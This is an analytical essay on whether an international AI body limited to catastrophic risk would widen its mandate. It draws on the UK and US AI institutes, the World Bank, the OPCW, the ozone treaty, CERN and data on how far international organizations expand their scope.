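In the principal-agent view, which political scientists borrowed from economics, member states have much more control. They are the principals and the organization is their agent. They can cut its budget, replace its head or overrule it, so staff can drift only to the extent that members don't notice or can't agree on a response.

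Disagreement can leave staff a lot of room, though. Put the possible mandates of an AI body on a scale from 0 (extinction only) to 10 (general regulation of AI). Suppose Washington wants 2 and Beijing wants 5, and each prefers whatever is closer to its own position. If the two must act together to overrule the staff, the staff can settle on any mandate $x$ with

$$2 \le x \le 5$$

because every correction would leave one of the two governments worse off. If the staff went to 7, both would prefer 5 and would pull them back. Now add a third government that wants 9 and let the majority decide. Two of the three can always agree to return to 5 from anywhere else, so in theory the staff have no discretion at all. A veto that protects a narrow mandate against new members can therefore weaken the members' control over their own staff.

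MIRI's draft avoids this for some decisions. Under its thirty-day rule, a Director-General's emergency change ends, rather than staying in force, if Washington and Beijing disagree about it. But a new test suite or research grant would probably never come before the council.

### The World Bank's economic clause

The World Bank's 1944 founding articles contain a limit much like the one a catastrophe-only body would have. They forbid the Bank and its officers from interfering in members' political affairs, and add that "only economic considerations shall be relevant" to their decisions. Members never amended the clause, but in 1990 the Bank's general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, advised that the Bank could work on governance, such as civil service reform, where this had a significant effect on the economy. In 1996 its president, James Wolfensohn, urged it to fight "the cancer of corruption",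 a subject the Bank had long avoided as political.

By 2001 the World Bank's work overlapped with that of UNESCO and the WHO. That year Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the Bank, attacked its expansion in "The World Bank's Mission Creep", published in *Foreign Affairs*. An article archived by Global Policy Forum quotes her complaint that the Bank had embraced "an unachievable vision" of conquering global poverty, and that its mission had become too complex for anyone to manage. She wanted it to go "back to basics".

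Rueger's *From Reluctant Champion to Development Ringmaster* gives a more sympathetic explanation, that the Bank learned from trying to carry out its original economic mission. This seems a good reply, because a lender that pays for a road and watches officials steal the money has learned something true about development, and it would be odd to forbid it to act on that.

Member states were also more involved than "mission creep" suggests. A 2003 study of the Bank's environmental lending by Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney found that large reforms came after the Bank's main shareholders, prompted by the US Congress, insisted on them. Governments may partly have asked for what looks like staff ambition. They have also declined to shrink the Bank. In 2006 Einhorn called for the Bank to close its main lending arm and stop lending to middle-income countries, according to IDEAs, but it still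 makes those loans.

Shihata's reasoning could easily be applied to AI. A lawyer for a catastrophe-only body could argue that election lies weaken the governments that have to keep dangerous AI under control, and are therefore relevant to preventing catastrophe. Each step in that argument is plausible. A clause that limits the body to whatever is "relevant" to catastrophe wouldn't rule the argument out, but a clause that lists the harms and excludes their more remote causes might.

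### Britain's institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control (eWeek). In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). Parliament didn't have to vote on the change because no statute had created the institute.

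People disagreed about how much had changed. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", and reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, was alarmed. Hogarth and Kyle may have been right about most of the daily work. But a public promise to leave a subject alone affects what staff propose next, even if few of them were working on it.

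The new remit also added crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, which Kyle (2025) listed alongside chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks in a letter to a parliamentary committee. A new criminal misuse team would work on these crimes, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. They are serious, but they fall outside a catastrophe-only mandate. Research on stopping a model from producing abuse images is also research on restricting content, so the institute took on one content problem while dropping others.

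Five months after the disclaimer, researchers from the institute and several universities released *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study set no rules on what models may say, and there are good security reasons to measure how persuasive they are. Still, it shows how much an institute can work on political speech after saying it won't focus on speech.

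The institute still has no regulatory powers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the institute nevertheless had influence across the British government, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had credited it in their own documents with finding vulnerabilities in their new models.

### The American centre and Chinese models

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is in the Commerce Department. The institute came under political pressure before it was renamed. In early 2025 officials told staff to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in the systems they evaluated, according to a Wired report cited in Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

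In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said its primary role was more or less the same. That was true of the testing, but the article missed some of the new instructions.

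NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current brief. The centre took this name in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to use his preferred term for AI. The national security part of the brief is narrow, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". But the centre must also assess international competition, the adoption of foreign systems and "malign foreign influence", and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre therefore tests companies' systems for danger while representing the commercial interests of some of those companies abroad.

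It did score political narratives. In July 2025, Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* reported that the State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models standard questions, in Chinese and English, to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions. That month the White House's AI Action Plan called for evaluating Chinese frontier models' "alignment with state narratives", in the words of South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*.

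NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September, compares three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones did. DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

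NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, explains how the "CCP alignment score" is calculated. The staff attach party talking points to each question, and the score is the average percentage of these points that a model agrees with. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. The staff had expanded both the questions and the list of narratives in under three months, so these scores aren't comparable with DeepSeek's from September.

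There is a reasonable security case for such a test, since people may trust a chatbot that quietly repeats a foreign government's claims, and a company that builds a product on the model would want to know. But officials of one government decided which statements were misleading, and the score covers only a rival's narratives. A Chinese institute could just as easily build the reverse test. The centre was evaluating content rather than regulating it, because it couldn't order DeepSeek to change an answer.

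The September report also covered economics, finding that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported in July 2026 that officials had later considered making Americans get a licence to use some Chinese companies' software, but opponents inside the administration prevailed. If the officials had gone ahead, another office would have issued the order, but the centre's evaluations would have been an obvious justification for restricting a market.

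The staff also published results that did not suit American companies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, reports that the new Chinese model was cheaper to use than the closest American one on five of seven benchmarks. The evaluation covers five technical fields and cost, and it includes no political score.

An agency can also take up work on a subject after being told to remove the word for it from its guidance. Under the AI Action Plan, NIST was to remove the word "misinformation" from its guidance on AI risk, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Yet in 2026 NIST reorganized a consortium of outside experts and assigned one of its groups to explore solutions to misinformation, among other flaws. The new justification was to help intelligence analysts use language models, according to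 ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*.

### Control from the White House

The events of 2026 mostly concerned who controlled the centre. In April the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Between the two departures, administration officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Publication may not have stopped completely, because NIST's page lists a mid-June assessment of a Chinese model.

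In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By November officials had asked the centre to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The centre still had no permanent head, and its budget was \$10 million a year. The British institute's budget was about eight times as large according to the Associated Press, and almost six times as large according to Transformer.

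Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both are possible, but so little has been published since June that outsiders would have trouble telling which is happening.

Staff may also change their work before anyone instructs them to. In October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 ways around the safeguards of several AI systems in an exercise that NIST helped to run. NIST never published the report on the exercise. The Decoder reports claims that NIST withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, although a former employee said that publishing such work had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. If the claims are right, the threat of new political direction was enough to stop publication.

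A law could make the American centre harder to redirect. A bill before the House Science Committee in June 2026 would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST and list its activities in statute (House Science Committee, 2026). A president couldn't rewrite that list alone, but could still choose who ran the centre and ask Congress to give it very little money.

### The network and the summits

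The institutes' international network is closer in form to a treaty body, though it has no treaty. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists three initial priorities, the first of which is managing the risks of synthetic content, meaning AI-made text, images, sound and video. The joint research agenda covered fraud, impersonation and sexual images, as well as ways to label AI-made material. The first joint test covered general academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages, and neither it nor the work on synthetic content was about mass death.

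Outside money supported the research on synthetic content. Counting one year of South Korea's four-year pledge, the commitments came to about \$11.3 million. Two foundations and a fund backed by AI developers and philanthropies promised \$4.25 million, or

$$\frac{4.25}{11.27}\approx 38\ \text{percent}$$

of the total. This was the network's own agenda, so the donors can't be said to have imposed it. But a secretariat that can raise more than a third of a programme's cost elsewhere depends less on the members' approval of its budget, and it will find some subjects much easier to fund than others. Founders could require the members to approve outside grants one by one.

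The network then narrowed its public focus to measurement and dropped the word "safety" from its name. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator and the same ten members, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. Two months later it published its areas of agreement on running automated tests.

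Technical work of this kind can still have political aims. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the American purpose in the network as promoting practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The other nine members may not have accepted that purpose, and a list of good testing practices is hard to turn into propaganda. The American purpose would matter more if the network began choosing which political questions to test.

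The international AI summits shifted from safety toward broader economic and social questions. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. It also mentioned bias and privacy. The Seoul summit of May 2024 added innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. France called its February 2025 summit in Paris the AI Action Summit, and the summit's statement covered work, the environment and avoiding market concentration. About 60 countries signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. India called its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. One of its seven working groups was about safe and trusted AI, while others covered jobs and skills, access to computing resources and economic development.

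The summits had no founding text limiting their scope, so they could not breach one. Each host chose an agenda that suited its own interests, and India's was bound to cover access more than Britain's. The agenda of a treaty body with a rotating chair could shift in the same way at every annual meeting. Such shifts can also be reversed. The Barbados summit of November 2026 was again about AI safety, though participants made many economic demands.

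### Narrowing, widening and redirection

Some of these changes narrowed an institution's work by dropping a subject, and some added one. Others redirected the work, keeping much the same subject and tools but using them for a different purpose. The table sorts the changes by comparison with what each institution did before, except where noted.

| Change | Kind | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's institute gives up bias and free speech | Narrowing | Ministers |
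| Britain's institute forms a team for fraud and child sexual abuse | Widening, measured against a catastrophe-only mandate | Ministers |
| The American centre takes on competitiveness and foreign rules | Widening and redirection | The commerce secretary |
| The American centre scores Chinese political narratives | Widening into content | The White House ordered it and staff helped build the test |
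| The American centre stops most publication and reports to the White House | Redirection | White House officials |
| The network moves from synthetic content to methods of evaluation | Narrowing | Member institutes |
| The summits take up jobs, market concentration and development | Widening | Host governments |

Governments, rather than ambitious staff, made most of these changes. NIST wrote its 2024 guidance on synthetic content in response to an order from President Biden, although the guidance can look like staff broadening their own work. The British persuasion study and the growth of the American list of narratives between September and December 2025 are more likely examples of staff initiative. The overall pattern fits the principal-agent view better than Barnett and Finnemore's. The comparison is slightly biased, however, because ministers announce their changes in press releases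 and staff seldom do.

### How a treaty body would differ

A national institute answers to one government, so a single minister can quickly give it a new name and brief. A treaty body answers to many governments, and no single member could redirect it so quickly. The record of national institutes since 2025 therefore overstates that danger for a treaty body. It probably understates the danger of drift by staff, who have more freedom when the governments above them disagree.

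Less also depends on these institutes' test results. Transformer points out that neither AI companies nor federal officials are legally obliged to listen to the American centre. The centre reportedly tested Anthropic's models days before the government restricted them in June 2026, but its results seem to have had little influence on that decision. We therefore can't learn from these institutes what happens when a test result decides whether a company may train or sell a model. Companies and governments would fight harder over what such a test covers. That might restrain the evaluators, or it might make capturing them more worthwhile.

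None of these institutes began with a mandate limited to catastrophic risk either, so they can't show how well one holds. They do show that a government can drop a disclaimer it made in a press release whenever it wants. British ministers, for example, could bring bias and free speech back into their institute's work the same way they removed them.

Treaty bodies have some protection against political control, but governments have got around it. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose plans included bringing Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. The United States paid about a fifth of the organization's budget and let other members know that the money was at risk. Members voted to dismiss him by 48 to seven, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the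 following year and awarded him damages, but he had already been replaced. The organization's mandate did not widen, but a director of an AI body who knew of the case might hesitate to refuse a large contributor's request for a new kind of test.

The body would probably also recruit from the national institutes and borrow their tests, because few other people know how to do the work. An American evaluator might bring a benchmark for Communist Party narratives, and a Chinese colleague might bring the official list that starts with content violating "core socialist values". Each would recognize the other's test as political. The risk of drift is greater with tests that all the institutes already use, such as those for political persuasion or sexual images, because nobody would have a reason to ask whether the founding text allowed them.

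## How often international bodies outgrow their mandates

The whaling commission, UNESCO and the Financial Action Task Force show how a body's purpose can change. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because hardly anyone writes about international organizations that keep to their original purpose.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose there are 100 bodies with narrow mandates, 10 of them drift, and a body that drifts is 20 times as likely to attract a case study. The share of case studies that describe drift is then

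$$\frac{10\times 20}{10\times 20+90\times 1}\approx 0.69$$

so someone who read only case studies would think that most narrow bodies drift, when only one in ten does. To get a better estimate, researchers have to choose organizations without regard to whether they drifted, and then count.

### Seventy-six organizations since 1950

*A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) tracks 76 organizations from 1950 to 2010. For each year, it records which of 25 policies, such as health, trade or migration, each organization was responsible for. It uses eight legal, financial and organizational indicators, so a new policy counted only if it appeared in something such as a budget line, a protocol or a new working group.

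They also sorted the organizations by the wording of their founding contracts. The sample contains 32 general-purpose organizations, which have an open-ended aim like the European Union's "ever closer union", and 44 task-specific organizations, which have a clearly stated problem to solve.

The general-purpose organizations took on an average of 6.2 new policies between their founding and 2010, while the task-specific ones took on about one. The yearly averages are 0.185 and 0.022, or roughly one new policy every five years compared with one every 45 years.

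A catastrophe-only body would be task-specific, so the lower rate is the natural starting point for estimating its chance of widening. By the same calculation as for the invented 5 percent risk earlier, a yearly chance of 2.2 percent gives this chance of at least one new policy within 20 years:

$$1-0.978^{20}\approx 0.36$$

This includes new policies that few sceptics worry about, such as transport. By a fairly strict count, seven of the 25 policies concern the media or the economy (culture and media, competition, industrial policy, taxation and macroeconomic policy, trade, financial stabilization and financial regulation). If additions fell evenly on the 24 policies that a single-policy body doesn't already have, the chance of moving into one of those seven within 20 years would be

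$$1-\left(1-0.022\times\tfrac{7}{24}\right)^{20}\approx 0.12$$

The 12 percent figure is only a rough estimate. A few organizations may account for most of the additions, which would make the chance lower for a typical body. But AI is much closer to the media than to fisheries, which would make the chance higher for an AI body. Still, 12 percent is a better starting point than a guess based on UNESCO.

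The data also suggest that new members use their votes mainly within an organization's existing subject. Thirty-one of the 44 task-specific organizations can admit a member by majority vote, while 28 of the 32 general-purpose ones require unanimity. Hooghe and Marks (2014) found that task-specific organizations also tend to have more pooling, meaning that their members more often give up their individual vetoes. These organizations gain an average of 1.3 members a year, or 26 in twenty years, nearly the 28 recruits that the eight states in the earlier example needed under a three-quarters rule. Narrow bodies have therefore been quite exposed to new majorities for decades, yet they have added very few policies.

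It is less clear that the wording of the contract keeps these bodies narrow. Founders who want a narrow body write a narrow contract, and the body may stay narrow because they still want it to. Hooghe and colleagues also argue that states sign open-ended contracts mostly with states they resemble in religion, culture, location, political system and legal tradition. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks's *Online appendix for "A Theory of International Organization"* (2019) links both this resemblance and open-ended contracts to a growing list of policies in most of its statistical models. But in one check, the effect of the contract is no longer statistically significant once the model includes resemblance. The diversity of the members may therefore explain much of why these bodies stay narrow. Both explanations predict that an AI body that includes the United States and China would keep to its original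 subject.

States can also replace a narrow contract with an open-ended one. *Discovering cooperation* (Lenz, Ceka and colleagues, 2022) followed 41 regional organizations up to 2019. Of the 16 that began with closed-ended contracts, three later switched to open-ended ones: Benelux, the Caribbean Community and IGAD, an East African organization.

The Intergovernmental Authority on Development (IGAD) is a useful precedent because its founders wanted it to deal with one kind of disaster. Six states created it in 1986 to coordinate their response to drought and famine. By 1993 it was mediating in Sudan's civil war. The members had a good reason to expand its work, since war was causing much of the hunger, but they did not formally agree to the wider role until 1996, when they signed a new founding agreement that covered conflict and economic cooperation.

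### What the counts miss

These data measure formal responsibility for a subject, so they miss changes of purpose within one subject. The whaling commission counts as a single-policy body both before and after it stopped commercial whaling. UNESCO's scores stay nearly constant for decades, including during the fight over international news. The sample also leaves out the Financial Action Task Force, so the data don't include the subjects that body has added.

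The data are particularly weak on content regulation. They treat "culture and media" as a single category, which could cover both an organization that restores temples and one that licenses reporters. The economic categories have the same problem, since a body that publishes trade statistics and one that sets tariffs both work on trade.

Job advertisements show some of the informal change. For the working paper *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, Liu (2026) collected 630,500 advertisements from 234 organizations between 2007 and 2024 and used a language model to sort the tasks by subject. The organizations regularly hired people for work outside their core subjects, even where their formal mandates hadn't changed. A former senior leader of the International Monetary Fund told Liu that its mandate was the same, but "what has been constantly changing is the application of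 these principles".

At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), only about 60 percent of the advertised work concerned energy. The rest covered subjects such as health, the environment and agriculture. This is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because under its 1956 statute the agency was already meant to increase the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity". That mandate includes work as far from reactor inspection as breeding hardier crops with radiation.

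Liu's more useful finding is that an organization's work tends to change when the priorities of its leading member change. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, organizations without an AI mandate started hiring for AI, but only where the member with the largest economy had made AI a priority. Organizations led by the United States also did less on climate after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. Liu's interviews suggest that senior staff usually start these changes because they anticipate what the leading government will value.

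Large members push back when staff go too far. In 2023 an official in the Biden administration, which supported climate cooperation, said the International Monetary Fund shouldn't be an expert on climate. In 2025 Scott Bessent complained that climate, gender and social policy were crowding out the Fund's main work. But Liu assumes each organization has one leading state, and an AI body led by Washington and Beijing would have two. Its staff might follow one government's priorities if the other didn't care enough to object.

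### Bodies that stop working

A new organization may be more likely to achieve too little than to expand too far. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied international economic organizations since 1950 and found that about 52 percent were functioning and 10 percent were essentially dead. Nearly 38 percent were what Gray calls zombies, which still operate but make no progress toward their mandates. Gray attributes much of the difference in outcomes to whether the staff are talented and have some autonomy.

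Over a longer period, many international bodies also disappear. Of 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 no longer existed by 2015, and about half of those had lasted less than twenty years. Organizations with a narrow purpose disappeared more often than those with a broad one. So a narrow purpose, which seems to protect a body from expanding its mandate, may also leave it with nothing to do when its problem or its sponsors go away.

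Subtracting one set of figures from the other would be misleading, because a dormant organization can still acquire a new policy on paper. Stagnation can also cause drift. In the 2000s, when few countries wanted to borrow from the International Monetary Fund, its managing director spoke of the need to keep it relevant. According to Liu, senior officials responded by pushing work on trade and oil, and later on climate and health. An AI body that had gone five years without finding a dangerous training run might face the same pressure, even if the lack of findings meant that it was succeeding.

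Withdrawals by member states can end a weak international organization. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that one in six withdrawals is followed by the organization's death. They argue that a single withdrawal seldom causes this, because the remaining members can adapt, but that several can remove much of the organization's funding and leadership.

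An arms-control treaty can stagnate even if no country leaves it, as the Biological Weapons Convention has. The convention took effect in 1975 and still has no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating a verification system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. An AI body limited to catastrophic risk seems at least as likely to stagnate in this way as to expand into regulating speech or markets, and stagnation would leave people much less safe.

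### Chemical weapons: more power over the same subject

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has kept to its subject since 1997, but its members have given it an important new power to say who carried out a chemical attack. Until 2018 its inspectors could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon in Syria but couldn't say who. A separate UN investigation identified those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017, as VOA reported. In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. That June, Britain asked a special session of the OPCW's members to let the organization name culprits.

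Thirty other countries supported the British draft, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control. Members defeated five proposed amendments and then passed the draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. It needed a two-thirds majority, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018) explained. Abstentions didn't count, so the draft received 77 percent of the votes. If they had counted, it would have received 62 percent and failed.

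Russia argued that naming culprits "goes beyond the mandate of the OPCW", according to AOL's *Chemical weapons watchdog given extra powers after UK pressure* (2018). In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), its delegate declared "categorical disagreement" with the result and objected to politicizing the organization. Russia had an obvious interest in the outcome, but its legal objection had some basis. A single negative vote can block an ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas supporters used a decision on how to implement the treaty, which needed only two-thirds. That decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), acknowledges that the UN Security Council has the main responsibility for peace and security.

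The new power soon had consequences for Syria. OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team Established by Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2019) records that the decision required staff to identify those who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The investigation team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used them in Ltamenah in March 2017. In 2020 the organization's council condemned the attacks and concluded that Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons, according to HSToday, a security news site. In 2021 members suspended Syria's right to vote.

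This change was a case of deepening, and two dozen members had voted against it. A majority could still change what the organization was able to do about its precisely defined subject, but that subject limited what the majority could plausibly ask for. Nobody could present a rule on propaganda about chemical attacks as a way of implementing a ban on chemical weapons.

The OPCW has also kept to chemical weapons in a harder case, after the largest part of its original work was complete. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the chemical weapons that member states had declared. The OPCW's staff have since emphasized preventing new chemical weapons, and members haven't given the organization another subject.

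### The ozone treaty takes on the climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how a mandate can widen with consent. It was created to phase out gases that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers replaced many of these gases with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate, in many cases more than a thousand times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

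In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling HFCs through the ozone treaty. India and several other countries objected that these gases were a matter for the climate treaties. After seven years of negotiations, governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, which gave developing countries later deadlines and money to help them comply. It came into force in 2019, but only for states that had ratified it. The US Senate didn't approve it until 2022, so for more than three years the United States belonged to the ozone treaty but had no duty under it to cut HFCs.

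Under the protocol, members can speed up the phase-out of a gas the treaty already controls, by a two-thirds vote if necessary, and the change binds all of them. But adding a new gas requires ratification. This division has worked for decades, and it is very close to the one suggested earlier for an AI body.

The consent isn't entirely free, because from 2033 members of the amendment must stop trading HFCs with countries that haven't joined it. A country that wants to import the gases therefore has to ratify. The ratification requirement meant that governments opposed to the change could bargain over it first and their legislatures could refuse it, but the treaty still expanded beyond its original subject.

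Supporters also argued persuasively that the ozone treaty's members had some responsibility for the damage from HFCs, because the treaty had created much of the demand for them. An AI body whose training limits had made chips scarce could similarly argue that it ought to regulate chip prices.

### CERN and a Latin American agency

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has hardly changed its subject since 1954. Its convention limits it to fundamental research and excludes military work. Hooghe and colleagues classify it as a single-policy organization. It is one of only two organizations in Lenz and colleagues' sample whose independent authority declined overall.

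CERN had a major opportunity to expand beyond physics. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there in 1989 to help physicists share information. An ambitious secretariat might have tried to run the web, and could have ended up setting rules for most of the world's online publishing. But CERN gave the software away in 1993. In December 1994 its members approved the Large Hadron Collider, an expensive particle accelerator, and the laboratory soon passed web development to other institutions.

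The collider explains much of this restraint. It was the costly task CERN's scientists cared about most, and CERN's members controlled the money. CERN also had no authority over web users, so keeping the web project would have brought it more work but little power. A body limited to catastrophic risk would be in a very different position, because companies and governments would already have to obey it.

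The agency that oversees the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean deals with a subject closer to catastrophic AI risk. It still works only on nuclear weapons and disarmament, and in 1992 its members left special inspections entirely to the IAEA. The agency is small, its members agree on the goal, and the IAEA has the inspectors. It stayed narrow partly because it has little that anyone else would want to use, which wouldn't be true of an AI body with the world's best evaluators.

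### Which features seem to matter

The table compares some of these bodies with the Financial Action Task Force, which widened quickly, and with MIRI's draft.

| Feature | OPCW | Ozone treaty | CERN | Financial Action Task Force | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Nearly every state | Every UN member | Mostly European states | About 40 members | United States and China at first, then nearly every state |
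| Voting | Two-thirds if consensus fails | Two-thirds for faster phase-outs; ratification for new gases | Majorities for most work; every member for treaty changes | Consensus, without ratification | Washington and Beijing must agree |
| Mandate | Precise about the harm, broad about the chemicals | A list of gases | One field of science | Members can rewrite it | Precise about the harm, adjustable on technical limits |
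| Money | All members contribute | Rich members help poor ones comply | Members contribute by income | Members contribute | Council members contribute |
| Leaving | 90 days' notice; limits on chemical trade | A year's notice; limits on trade in the gases | Fairly easy (Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983) | Easy, but its standards reach outsiders too | A year's notice; loss of large clusters and access to chips |

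Five cases are too few to separate the effect of each feature, but they are evidence against some simple explanations. A veto isn't enough to keep a body narrow, since the Financial Action Task Force decides by consensus, which lets any member block a decision, and it widened the most. Majority voting doesn't necessarily widen a body, because the OPCW uses it and has kept to its subject. Small membership doesn't explain why CERN stayed narrow, as the task force is also small. Members control the budget in all five cases, so budget control explains little of the difference between them, although it may explain why none moved far against its largest contributors' wishes.

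The precision of the mandate and the procedure for changing it look more important. The task force's members could add a subject at a meeting, while the ozone treaty's members had to negotiate for years and then ratify the result. How much a government would lose by leaving probably matters more after a change than before it, because a government that would lose too much has to accept a change it voted against.

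The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues combines a narrow definition of the harm with strong inspection powers and severe consequences for leaving. It most resembles an OPCW with a veto, so deepening again looks more likely than widening. Because the draft lets a few governments modify the agreement quickly, states outside the council would have less protection than they have under the ozone treaty.

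The framework convention that Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues propose would add protocols on new subjects over time, so the growth rate for general-purpose organizations is probably a better guide to its future. The call by the Norwegian and Finnish leaders is too vague to classify. The IAEA, which Støre used as a comparison, would be an awkward model for a narrow body, because founders who copied its statute would give an AI body a mission to spread the benefits of AI from the first day. OpenAI made the same comparison but included an explicit limit, which would matter a good deal if a treaty kept it.

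Even with a well-drafted mandate, a catastrophe-only body might not stay as narrow as the average task-specific organization. Hooghe and colleagues expect such organizations to take on new policies when the problem they were founded to solve spreads into other areas. The models that a catastrophe-only body would test are already used in banking and elections, whereas whaling doesn't spread into either. One new policy every 45 years is therefore probably too low an estimate for an AI body.
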